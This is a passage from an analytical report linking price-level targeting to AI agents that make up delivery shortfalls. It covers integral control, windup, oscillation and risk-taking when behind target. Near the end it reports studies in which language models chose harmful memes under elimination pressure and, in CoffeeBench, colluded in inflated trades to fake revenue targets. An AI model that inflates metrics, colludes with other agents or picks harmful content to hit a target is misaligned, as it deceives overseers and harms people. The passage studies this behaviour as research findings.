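Some of these results are compatible. An average can pass 2% early, as Romer and Romer found, and still rise more slowly than current inflation, so a bank that sets its rate by the average will raise it more slowly. But the evidence that the Fed did this is thin. Cardamone and colleagues had only 57 monthly observations from an unusual period. Their equation also assumes that the Fed responds to unemployment in steady proportion, so it can't easily represent a bank that waits for full employment before raising rates. Such a bank would also raise rates late and then quickly, which could look like a response to average inflation.

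Cardamone and colleagues also cite two studies of inflation. One found that the switch to averaging raised inflation by about one percentage point. The other found that bond prices suggested the Fed had begun to give inflation less weight, and that this change accounted for about half of the rise in inflation after the pandemic. Averaging probably contributed, but the best evidence on timing suggests that the employment condition was the main cause of the delay.

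That condition was a different kind of promise, and the Fed kept it. The guidance let the Fed change course if risks emerged, but policymakers never used that clause. Romer and Romer conclude that policymakers felt bound by what they had said. Whereas Kydland and Prescott's problem is that a policymaker will break a useful promise, the Fed's problem in 2021 was that it kept a promise designed for low inflation after inflation had become high.

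### The choice of targets since 2025

Warsh (2026) called 2% "a firm, fixed target" in *In Our Time*, a speech he gave in August as chair of the Fed, and said the central bank was responsible for 65 months of high inflation. He didn't propose to reverse any of that inflation. His standard was that underlying inflation should be moving towards the target "clearly and at sufficient speed", so his target was for the inflation rate.

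Even if inflation had averaged only one point above target over the 65 months, prices would be more than 5% above a 2% path, and returning to that path at 1% inflation would take another five years or more. At least on Clarida's reading, the Fed breaks no promise by leaving prices above the path, because its 2020 strategy promised to make up only for shortfalls.

Warsh also objected to "quasi-commitments on interest rates", which he said limit policymakers' freedom to make the right decision when the time comes. This is an argument for discretion, and it fits what happened in 2021. It isn't quite an objection to a level target, though, because a level target commits the bank to a result and leaves it free to choose whatever interest rates will achieve it.

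Canada renewed its 2% inflation target in November 2026. The agreement lasts five years and keeps the target at the midpoint of a 1% to 3% range, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Canada renews inflation target under five-year framework*. The central bank said the framework had performed well during its biggest test.

At the start of the review, Macklem said it was "not the time to question the anchor", and for the first time since 1995 the bank ruled out rethinking the 2% target (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), so the renewal isn't evidence that Canada compared the alternatives again and rejected compensation. The decision does show how much the bank values a target that people already believe. A better rule might not be worth the transition if people would take years to learn it, as in Bodenstein and colleagues' model.

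### Who would act on an AI agent's promise

None of this evidence concerns AI agents. Applying it to them is an inference, and it holds only if somebody acts on what they expect the agent to do. A user such as the warehouse's customer, or another AI agent that buys for that customer, might wait for late units instead of buying them elsewhere. The operator (the company that runs the agent) might keep less spare capacity.

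Suppose the agent has delivered 6 units instead of 10, and the customer can replace the missing 4 elsewhere at a cost of 30 points. Waiting costs the customer 3 points if the agent makes up the units next week and 60 if it doesn't. Using the figures from section 4, delivering 14 units instead of 10 costs the operator 16 points. The combined costs are then:

| | Agent delivers 14 | Agent delivers 10 |
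|---|---|---|
| Customer waits | 3 + 16 = 19 | 60 |
| Customer buys elsewhere | 30 + 16 = 46 | 30 |

Compensation gives the best result if the customer relies on it, but it is worse than doing nothing if the customer has already bought the units elsewhere. The customer should wait only if the chance of repayment is above about 53%. Once the customer has waited, the operator can save 16 points by cancelling the debt. The central bank has the same problem, but here the operator saves at the customer's expense.

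### Whether fixing the objective solves the problem

An agent whose objective includes its accumulated shortfall doesn't face this temptation itself, for the same reason as Vestin's central bank in section 2. But the operator can still reset the record of the shortfall, retrain the agent or replace it, and has most reason to do so when making up the shortfall is burdensome. The operator is then in much the same position as Cateau and Shukayev's bank, which may start a new path when the old one becomes too burdensome. Customers who understand this will trust the promise only as much as they trust the operator.

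A contract is a safer way to commit than making the objective impossible to change, which would leave the operator unable to correct an agent that had gone wrong. Suppose the operator owes the customer a refund of 20 points if the missing units don't arrive. Delivering them costs only 16 points, so the operator will normally deliver, and the customer can see why. If something is wrong with the agent, the operator can still stop it and pay the refund. A refund of 57 points would leave the customer as well off as if the units had arrived.

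The Fed's experience in 2021 is a warning against promises that outlast their usefulness. If the customer has bought the 4 units elsewhere, an agent that delivers them anyway wastes 16 points. One solution is to let the customer, but not the operator, cancel the debt. The customer has no reason to cancel units it still needs, so this doesn't weaken the promise. A central bank can't do the same, because its promise is to everyone who sets prices and no one person can release the bank from it.

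Customers also have to find out what the agent will do. Announcing its objective may not be enough, because training doesn't guarantee that an agent pursues the objective its designer wrote down. Some of the decision transformers in section 3 had an accurate record of their shortfall but barely responded to it. Other AI agents might read a published objective more carefully than people do, but they would have the same reason to doubt that it described the agent's behaviour.

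Customers could instead judge by experience, as the public does in Bodenstein and colleagues' model, but they would learn slowly. An agent has to miss a target before they can see whether it compensates, so a reliable agent gives them few chances to learn. Like a central bank at zero interest rates, an agent that can't deliver more than 10 units a week also gives them no information while it is behind, because it delivers 10 whether it has a rate target or a level target. The operator could help by publishing the agent's recorded shortfall and how many units it would deliver if it had the capacity, much as people in the model learned faster when they could see the notional rate.

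No published experiment appears to have tested whether people or other AI agents change their plans because they expect an agent to compensate. The experiments in section 3 measured whether agents could reach a chosen total, and nobody in them had to decide beforehand whether to rely on the agent. A direct test could give two groups of customers agents with the same record of shortfalls, but only one group's agents would make up what they missed. It could then compare how much emergency stock each group chooses to hold. To test commitment as well, the experiment would need to let some operators cancel what the agent owes after their customers had chosen.

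## Overshooting and the accumulation of error

An agent that corrects for the sum of its past misses can deliver well above its target, and can keep doing so long after the cause of the misses has gone. A customer who trusts the agent to make up a shortfall may then receive more units in a week than they want. Engineers know this problem from controlling heating systems, motors and aircraft.

### Integral control

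The simplest correction is proportional to the latest error. Suppose a fault in the conveyor loses 2 units a week, and the agent adds half of last week's error to its aim of 10. Its deliveries settle at about 8.7 units a week. They can't settle at 10, because with no error there would be no correction, and the fault would bring the error back. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives this reason for adding a second kind of control. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot driving up a slope. The robot needs a constant force to balance gravity, and proportional control supplies that force only while the robot is going too slowly.

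*Integral control* responds to the sum of past errors instead. That sum is the accumulated shortfall $S_t$ from section 1. If the agent corrects a share $K$ of it each week and the fault loses $d$ units, then

$$a_t = x^* + K S_{t-1}, \qquad x_t = a_t - d.$$

With a target of 10, a loss of 2 and $K=\tfrac12$, deliveries run as follows.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Much later | Fault ends | Next week | Week after |
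|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Error | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Accumulated shortfall | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

While the fault lasts, the shortfall follows $S_t=(1-K)S_{t-1}+d$ and settles at $d/K=4$ units. Half of that is the 2 extra units the agent has to aim for each week.

Integral control has removed the weekly error but hasn't made up the 4-unit shortfall. The agent can't make it up while the conveyor is faulty, because its correction depends on that accumulated shortfall. If nobody repairs the conveyor, the customer never gets the 4 units. When the conveyor is repaired, the agent is still adding 2 units to its aim, so it delivers 12 units, then 11, then 10.5, and so on, and these surpluses add up to the missing 4.

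A designer can separate correcting the ongoing error from making up past shortfalls. Resetting the sum to zero when the conveyor is repaired would prevent the overshoot, and the agent would no longer try to make up its past shortfall. Alternatively, an agent that had learned how much the fault reduces deliveries could add 2 units to its aim to offset the fault, and use the sum only to make up past shortfalls. If it started 4 units behind, it would deliver 12, 11 and 10.5 units with the conveyor still faulty.

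Letting old misses fade, as in section 5, weakens the correction. Under the decay rule there, a permanent fault leaves a permanent error of $(1-\delta)d$. With $\delta=\tfrac12$, the agent delivers 8 units in the first week and 9 every week after that, so its total keeps falling further behind. Decay limits the shortfall the agent carries forward after a temporary fault, but the agent needs some other way to detect a permanent one.

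Control engineers often treat the sum of past errors as part of the system's state, much like the augmented state in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) describes a standard controller of this kind, whose cost function can penalise both the sum and the current error.

### Windup

So far, the agent could aim as high as it liked. Suppose instead that it can aim for at most 11 units, and that the fault lasts ten weeks. The agent delivers 8 units in the first week and 9 in each of the other nine, so it ends 11 units behind. From the third week on, correcting for the accumulated shortfall would require an aim above 11, so the agent's aim stays at 11 even as the shortfall grows. By the time of the repair, the correction would require an aim of 15.5.

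This growth is called *windup*. After the repair, the agent delivers 11 units a week for ten weeks, as long as the fault lasted, before its deliveries start to fall back towards 10.

According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), windup is the most frequently documented problem with integral control in buildings. If a heating system is off overnight but its controller is still running, the accumulated error grows until morning, and the system usually overshoots the set temperature when it restarts. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes windup as routine in robotics, where large changes of target and load are common.

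*Anti-windup* methods limit the sum. The simplest, which *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses, stops the sum from growing once the action reaches its limit. In the example, the sum reaches 2 after the first week and stays there. After the repair, the agent delivers 11, then 10.5, then 10.25. The rule must still let the sum shrink at the limit, because if it froze the sum completely, the agent would aim for 11 forever.

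A second method, *back-calculation*, reduces the sum in proportion to the gap between the action the controller wants, $v_t$, and the action it can take, $a_t$:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+e_t-b\,(v_t-a_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is the week's error and $b$ sets how strongly the gap counts. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) explains that this strength determines how quickly the controller returns to within its limits. The table compares the methods after ten faulty weeks with $b=1$, and its figures are rounded.

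| Rule | Stored sum at the repair | Weeks at 11 afterwards | Units repaid | Units never repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum keeps growing | 11 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Back-calculation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Sum stops growing at the limit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The customer is 11 units short at the time of the repair in all three cases. Anti-windup shortens the overshoot by leaving most of that shortfall uncorrected. This suits a heating system, since people who were cold all night don't want the room too hot all day, but not the customer from section 3 who needs a fixed total.

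### Why a central bank keeps the debt

A central bank with a price-level target keeps adding up its shortfall while its interest rate is at the floor, and afterwards deliberately lets inflation overshoot, both of which anti-windup is meant to prevent.

Firms and households respond to the sum, as section 2 explained, but the conveyor doesn't. The stored units therefore don't help while the fault lasts, whereas the growing sum supports the economy while the bank can't cut its rate. Freezing the sum when the rate is at its floor would remove that support.

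The Reifschneider and Williams rule from section 5 shows how close the two designs are. The bank records the interest rate cuts that the rule calls for but the bank can't make. Back-calculation uses the same kind of gap, between the action the rule calls for and the action available. The engineer uses the gap to shrink the debt, while the bank treats it as the amount to make up later.

If people don't expect the catch-up, the bank is in the same position as the engineer. By the same argument, a designer should let an AI agent's shortfall grow while the agent is at its limit only if customers plan around the catch-up or somebody needs the total.

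### Delay and oscillation

An agent can also overshoot without reaching any limit, if its corrections take time to work. Suppose the warehouse has to book extra staff a week further ahead, so that each correction arrives one week later than before. The shortfall now follows

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+d-K S_{t-2}.$$

The agent sees a shortfall and orders a correction. Before that correction arrives, it sees the shortfall again and orders another. With the conveyor still losing 2 units a week and no limit on the aim, deliveries are:

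| Correction each week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the shortfall | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Half | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10 |
| All | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| All, less what is already on its way | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without the delay, an agent that corrected the whole shortfall would deliver 8 units in the first week and 10 every week after that. With the delay, its deliveries swing between 8 and 12 forever, repeating every six weeks.

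In general, deviations multiply each week by factors that solve $z^2-z+K=0$. When $K$ is above a quarter, these factors are complex numbers of size $\sqrt K$, so deliveries oscillate. The swings die out if $K$ is below 1, persist if it equals 1 and grow if it is larger. Without the delay, deliveries would settle for any $K$ below 2. *Physical AI* makes the same point about machines in general, that a correction in the right direction can destabilise a system if it arrives too late or is too strong.

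Correcting more slowly prevents the swings but leaves a larger shortfall, which settles at 8 units when $K$ is a quarter. In the last row of the table, the agent avoids this trade-off by subtracting the corrections it has already ordered before it orders another. Engineers use the same idea in a *Smith predictor*, which estimates the effect of actions that haven't yet shown up in the measurements. The predictor needs a reasonable model of the delay.

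### Windup in the training procedure

Training procedures can overshoot in the same way. The multiplier in section 6 raised the penalty after each violation and lowered it after each surplus. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this update is integral control, with the multiplier as the running sum. They trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and in most tasks they found oscillation or overshoot that was slow to settle.

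Raising the multiplier faster reduced the oscillation, but the penalty jumped between extremes and the agents earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues got better results by adding a term proportional to the current violation, which damped the swings, and a term that responds to the violation's rate of increase, which could act before the agent crossed the limit. They also kept the sum of past violations, because without it some violation would remain at the end of training.

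A multiplier can also wind up, meaning that the sum of past shortfalls behind it grows much faster than it can shrink. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) considers an agent that has to be safe with a probability of at least 0.999. A perfectly safe policy exceeds this by only 0.001, so the sum can fall by no more than that in each update. If an early policy is safe only 70% of the time, a single update adds 0.299, which then takes 299 perfectly safe updates to remove, and the agent is too cautious in the meantime. The paper's remedy is to stop the sum from growing while violations are large.

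*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average in which older violations gradually count for less. This shortens the period of excess caution, but it has the same weakness as decay in the warehouse. Once violations stop, the average gradually falls to zero, and so does the part of the penalty that depends on it.

A similar problem can occur in a trained agent that keeps no explicit sum of its errors. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes windup in the average action that a policy proposes. Once the proposed action passes the limit, raising it further has no effect on the environment, so the agent gets no feedback that would bring it back. The paper adapts back-calculation to correct this.

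### Adding a sum to a learned controller

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often settle slightly off target. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, attribute this error to approximate policies and limited training time. To reduce it, they gave the policy network two outputs for each action. The first is applied directly, and the second feeds a running total that the controller adds to the first. The network therefore learns what to accumulate, and a form of back-calculation reduces the total whenever the action would exceed its limits.

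They trained 550 agents of each kind for two simulated tasks, holding the voltage steady in a small power grid and controlling the current in an electric motor. The table gives the best agents' average score once conditions had settled. The score is the average square root of the error, after scaling, so zero is perfect. The last column shows the score of a conventional controller, which responds to the error at each moment and the sum of errors so far.

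| Task | Learned, no running total | Learned, with running total | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The running total lowered the score by 48% in the grid and 62% in the motor. Weber and colleagues report a reduction of up to 52%, but 52% is the share of the grid score that remained. In the motor, the conventional controller was still far more accurate. Training also became less reliable, and the median motor agent did slightly worse with the running total than without it.

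Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, changed the reward rather than the network. Their first task was to keep a car at a safe distance behind another. With a squared penalty, the trained agent settled 0.27 metres off the target distance. At their settings, an error of that size lowers the reward by about 0.0001 points per step, so training gets little signal to correct it. A numerical optimiser using the same penalty got within a thousandth of a millimetre of the target, so the objective itself wasn't at fault.

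Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the accumulated absolute error. When they summed errors from the start, the large early errors dominated, so training was very slow and sometimes failed to converge. To fix this, they tried counting errors only after the car should have settled, and also tried giving later errors more weight.

| Reward | Final error, following a car | Final error, changing lane |
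|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.27 m | 0.023 m |
| With late errors accumulated | 0.0073 m | 0.00018 m |
| With later errors weighted more | 0.0092 m | 0.00049 m |

This differs from the usual integral control because the sum uses absolute errors, so an overshoot adds to it and the agent can never offset an earlier error. The agent also doesn't observe the sum. Its inputs in the first task are the distance error, the difference in speed and its own acceleration. In the terms of section 1, the sum belongs to the trainer's memory, and the trained agent has learned to make smaller errors without keeping a record of past ones.

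### A flight test and a fusion experiment

Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, tested a learned controller on a real drone. Its inputs included running sums of the roll and pitch errors, and these sums shrank by 1% at each step. In the simulator, the controller used them to reduce lasting errors. In flight, it followed commands about as well as a standard autopilot, except that it stayed consistently off target.

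The fading doesn't fully explain the error. Bøhn and colleagues also tried sums that faded more slowly or not at all, a separate sum with learned strength, different rewards, and disturbances during training. Some of these changes reduced the error, but none removed it. They suspect the controller had adapted too closely to the simulator. Errors were larger in flight than in simulation, and the network's response to the sums may have levelled off too early.

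Bøhn and colleagues corrected the lasting error from outside the network by estimating it and adding it to the controller's target. This fully compensated for the error in a flight test. A simple integral controller could make this adjustment automatically. When the aircraft flew a planned route, its guidance system had a similar effect because it kept changing the target until the aircraft was back on course.

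Delay also made the first controllers oscillate so badly that the team had to halve their outputs to keep the aircraft flying. The real delay was probably about 10 milliseconds, but training with a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds almost eliminated the oscillation, apparently because it taught the controller to react less aggressively.

More recent work also puts the sum outside the learned policy. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to hold hot plasma at the right height inside a fusion device, then supplied the accumulated error separately, as an extra input or a small correction to the output. The table shows simulated results on a plasma the controllers hadn't trained on. The error score gives more weight to errors that persist, and lower is better. The model-based controller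 is a conventional one that engineers calculate from a simplified model of the plasma.

| Controller | Error score | Coil voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controller in use | 6.67 | 35.7 |
| Model-based | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| Model-based, with sum | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| Learned | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| Learned, with sum | 3.06 | 30.3 |

In simulation, the sum cut the learned controller's error score by 78%, but the controller used more voltage. The largest deviation was 36.8 millimetres with or without the sum. The learned controller also ran on the real device in more than ten experiments and typically stayed within a few millimetres of its target. Xing and colleagues don't compare versions with and without the sum in those experiments, so the evidence for the sum comes from simulation.

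All these researchers wanted to remove errors, not compensate for past ones, and most of their scores count an overshoot as a further error. Their results support giving an agent a record of its misses so that it can correct a lasting fault, but they are not evidence that it should later deliver the missing units. The flight test also suggests keeping the record in a separate program that adjusts the agent's target. For a delivery agent, this would resemble the return-to-go in section 3. It would work only if the agent responded to the adjusted target, which some decision transformers barely did.

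## What an agent does when it is behind target

In the examples so far, an agent that fell behind aimed higher. It may also be able to take more risk, but whether it should do so depends on how its objective scores the final total.

### When gambling is the best choice

Suppose an agent has to deliver 20 units over two weeks and delivered 6 in the first. In the second week it can run the conveyor at its usual speed, which delivers exactly 10 units, or at a faster setting, which delivers 16 units with probability 0.3 and otherwise jams after 4. The faster setting delivers 7.6 units on average.

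The agent ends with 16 units at the usual speed, and with 22 or 10 at the fast setting.

| What the objective counts | Usual speed | Fast setting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching 20 | 0 | 0.3 | Fast |
| Expected shortfall below 20 | 4 | 7 | Usual |
| Expected squared gap from 20 | 16 | 71.2 | Usual |

If the customer's machine won't run with fewer than 20 units, then 16 units are worth no more than 10 units, and the agent is right to gamble. If every missing unit does some harm, the agent should take the guaranteed 10 units.

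An agent that scores only if it reaches 20 units behaves differently depending on how far behind it is. If it had delivered 10 in the first week, working at the usual speed would bring it to 20 for certain, so it wouldn't gamble. If it had delivered only 2, even 16 more would leave it short, so it would have no reason to prefer delivering 10 more to delivering 4.

Many objectives mix the two kinds of score. If each unit is worth 1 point and reaching 20 units earns a bonus of $B$, the agent earns 10 points at the usual speed and an average of $7.6+0.3B$ at the fast setting. It chooses the fast setting if the bonus is above 8 points.

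A limit on the penalty can have the same effect. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each missing unit, up to a maximum of $c$. At the usual speed it loses 4 points, or $c$ if that is less. At the fast setting it loses, on average, 0.7 times the smaller of 10 and $c$. The agent gambles on the fast setting whenever $c$ is below about 5.7, because the penalty for a jam is then not much larger than the penalty for an ordinary shortfall. The debt ceilings in section 5 can create the same incentive, since misses beyond the ceiling add nothing to what the agent owes.

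A squared penalty discourages gambling but doesn't rule it out. The expected squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance, which for the fast setting is $6.4^2+30.24=71.2$. Now add a third setting that delivers 5 or 17 units with equal probability, so that it averages 11 with a variance of 36. If the agent needs $g$ units this week and no weeks remain after it, this setting beats the usual speed when

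$$(g-11)^2+36<(g-10)^2,$$

which means when $g$ is above 28.5. An agent with a rate target always needs 10 and never takes the risk. An agent with a level target takes it once it is more than 18.5 units behind. Compensation can therefore make an agent take more risk even under a smooth penalty, although only where the risky option delivers more on average. However far behind it is, this agent never chooses the fast setting.

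### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory of gambling for a fixed target in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). In one of their problems, a gambler who needs a certain sum can bet any amount at even money, but wins each bet less than half the time. The best strategy is *bold play*, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

A gambler who has 25 dollars and needs 100 would stake all 25 and then, after a win, all 50. The table compares this with staking one dollar at a time until the money reaches 100 or runs out.

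| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play | One dollar at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| 55% | 30% | 99% |

The gambler should make as few bets as possible when the odds are unfavourable, because each extra bet means facing those odds again. If the odds are favourable, making many small bets nearly always succeeds.

A delivery agent's ordinary work resembles the favourable game, because each extra week adds more units. The agent has a reason to gamble only when it lacks the time or capacity to reach the target through ordinary work. In the example above, a third week at the usual speed would bring the total to 26. If the customer can wait, extending the deadline removes the reason to gamble without changing the objective.

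An objective can also make past losses irrelevant to how much risk to take. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, tested language models as gamblers and rewarded them after each round of bets with

$$r_t=\log\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t},$$

where $W_t$ is the money the agent has. Under this reward, if a bet wins with probability $p$ and pays a profit of $b$ dollars per dollar staked, the best share of the money to stake is

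$$f=\frac{bp-(1-p)}{b}.$$

This formula, known as the Kelly criterion, includes neither a target nor earlier losses. For the even-money bets in the table, it gives a stake of 10% when the chance of winning is 55%. At 45% the result is negative, so the agent shouldn't bet, even if it has just lost most of its money.

### Six language models at a slot machine

A language model can bet badly without being given a threshold. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play games in which players lose money on average. Two were small open models (Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B) and four were closed (Claude-3.5-Haiku, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini).

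One game was a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar staked lost 10 cents on average. The Kelly formula gives a stake of −5%, which means not playing. The models started with 100 dollars and could stop whenever they liked. In some games every stake was 10 dollars, and in others the model could choose any stake from 5 to 100 dollars. Each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games with the fixed stake, but when the models could choose, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

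After a single loss, the share of their balance that models staked rose by 58% when they could choose the stake and by 10% when it was fixed. With a fixed stake, the share rose only because the loss had shrunk the balance, and 10 dollars is a larger share of 90 than of 100.

The 58% figure is an imperfect measure of chasing losses. Lee and colleagues counted any fall in the share staked as zero before averaging, so even a model that varied its stakes at random would appear to raise them. Models that could choose their stakes also raised the share by 28% after a single win, when they had nothing to recover.

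A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Stake fixed at 70 dollars | 2% |
| Model chooses a stake once, up to 70 | 5% |
| Model can choose again every round, up to 70 | 85% |
| Model can choose again every round, up to 100 | 80% |

Whether the model could change its stake accounted for nearly all the difference in bankruptcies. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could change the stake, it played about 16 rounds. Some of the extra bankruptcies therefore came from playing a losing game for longer, and the totals don't show how many came from larger stakes after losses. In a similar comparison, Gemma-2-9B's bankruptcy rate rose from 1% to 15%.

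Lee and colleagues measured the separate effect of goals in an investment game. Each round, a model could leave safely or choose among three losing gambles with different amounts of risk. In some prompts the researchers asked the model to set its own target balance, in some they told it to maximise its final balance, and in others they did both or neither.

| Result | Without a goal prompt | With a goal prompt |
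|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy | 18.6–18.8% | 35.7–35.8% |
| Choices of the riskiest gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 47.8–49.8% |

Telling the models to maximise their final balance made no clear difference to the bankruptcy rate. The goal prompts increased the rate in all six models, by between 0.3 and 33 percentage points. The riskiest gamble had the same expected loss as the safest one, so choosing it raised the risk of bankruptcy without raising the average return.

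The models in this study set their own targets and often raised them during play. A model that raises its target puts itself further behind, even if it hasn't lost anything, so the study isn't clear evidence that a target makes an agent gamble to catch up. All six models are also older or small, and no one trained them to compensate for a shortfall. The study gives designers a reason to fix the target from outside and to limit how freely an agent can revise its stakes, but its results don't show how an agent with a fixed level target would behave.

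Explicitly telling models to maximise expected value helped somewhat in the slot machine task, narrowing the gap between free and fixed stakes in every model that had such a gap. Monitoring a model's internal activity was less promising. In the two open models, where researchers can inspect that activity, it explained at most about 15% of the variation in how much the models raised the share they staked after a loss.

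### Tests of newer models

Newer models seem less erratic with a single gamble. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller amount for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, well below the gamble's average payout of 10. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which on the paper's scale means choosing whichever option is worth more on average. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, especially when it chose for a person.

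A model that compares averages would choose the sure 10 units over the fast setting's average of 7.6, however far behind it was, unless its objective rewarded reaching 20. But these were single choices with no earlier losses, so applying them to an agent that is behind is an inference.

Some of the scenarios had a threshold, such as a result bad enough to close a bridge or get a bank seized. Models that avoided the gamble in these scenarios still avoided it when the researchers reworded the question. The safe option kept them clear of the threshold, but an agent that is behind may have a threshold it can get past only by gambling.

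Models with little left to lose don't necessarily become reckless. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker and cut one player's starting chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models entered fewer hands when they had fewer chips. GPT-5.4 still entered many but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The researchers set the starting chips, so the player had no losses of its own to recover, and it had no target to reach. Playing fewer hands can also be sound strategy when a player has few chips.

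*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of pressure from a target. In this simulation, language models earned points by choosing internet memes to post. Harmful memes were a gamble because the platform removed them 30% of the time and imposed a penalty. The best harmful meme earned 2,854 points on average, compared with 5,425 for the best harmless joke.

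The researchers changed one part of the pressure at a time for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B.

| Change | Effect on harmful choices, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target raised from 25,000 to 50,000 points | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Elimination added for missing the higher target | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Aggressive wording added as well | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

The higher target had no detectable effect until missing it meant elimination. This matches the earlier calculation, since elimination makes a near miss as bad as a large one. But the models weren't choosing well by that calculation. Even when a harmful meme stayed up, it earned only about 5% more than the best joke, so it was rarely worth the risk of removal under any objective. The models had information that the platform might remove harmful posts, but not about how the simulation set the rewards.

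A history of losses seems to have mattered less. In another comparison with the same three models, adding one to the prompt didn't increase harmful choices beyond the effect of the elimination rule. When ten models competed, those in the lower half of the ranking chose harmful memes 37.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those in the upper half.

In one apparent counterexample, models chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after the platform had removed a post, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. This difference could arise even if no model reacted to its losses, because the models that post harmful memes most often also have the most posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal.

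An agent that can't reach a target honestly may inflate the measure instead of taking a risk. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) simulated a coffee market in which language models ran competing firms. They gave two roasters a revenue target of 20,000 dollars in 30 days, more than any model had earned without a target, and threatened to replace a roaster that missed it.

GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other the same quantity of coffee at about 60 times the market price, so that both could record the revenue. When Kimi K3.1 Pro or another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the roasters made such trades in all three runs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they did so in two of three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, although it had the same target. In earlier runs without a target, no model under test had traded with its rival.

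GPT-6 Astra made its proposal to Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first day, before it could have fallen behind schedule. A target that looks out of reach can therefore be enough to prompt such a proposal, even without a past shortfall. A level target can put an agent in the same position after a bad run, because the amount it still needs may exceed what it can honestly deliver. The prompt also included a threat of replacement and a statement that only revenue counted, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects from the target's. Adding one sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated trades, but the agents then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost.

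Heavy losses alone aren't evidence that an agent is chasing them. In Grady and colleagues' simulation, models bet on a season of English football with no target beyond making their money grow. Every model lost money on average. The best lost 8%, and several lost nearly everything in some runs. A model can go broke because it overestimates its skill at prediction, and Grady and colleagues found that models failed to adapt their strategies after failures. To detect chasing, a researcher would have to compare the same model's stakes after losses and after wins, at the same odds and balance.

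A direct test would give a model a fixed target, let chance decide whether it fell behind, and then offer it a choice between a safe option and a gamble. None of these experiments did all three.

### Agents that copy lucky runs

The decision transformers in section 3 can gamble without any objective that favours it, because they imitate recorded runs that achieved the requested total.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain why more data doesn't help. Let $P(a)$ be how often action $a$ occurs in the records and $P(z\mid a)$ the chance that it produces result $z$. An agent that perfectly imitates the runs that ended in $z$ chooses $a$ with probability

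$$P(a\mid z)=\frac{P(z\mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a'}P(z\mid a')\,P(a')}.$$

In their example, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third action never pays exactly 1, and the records contain all three equally often. An agent asked for 1 therefore chooses the sure action two-thirds of the time and the losing gamble one-third of the time. Its average result is

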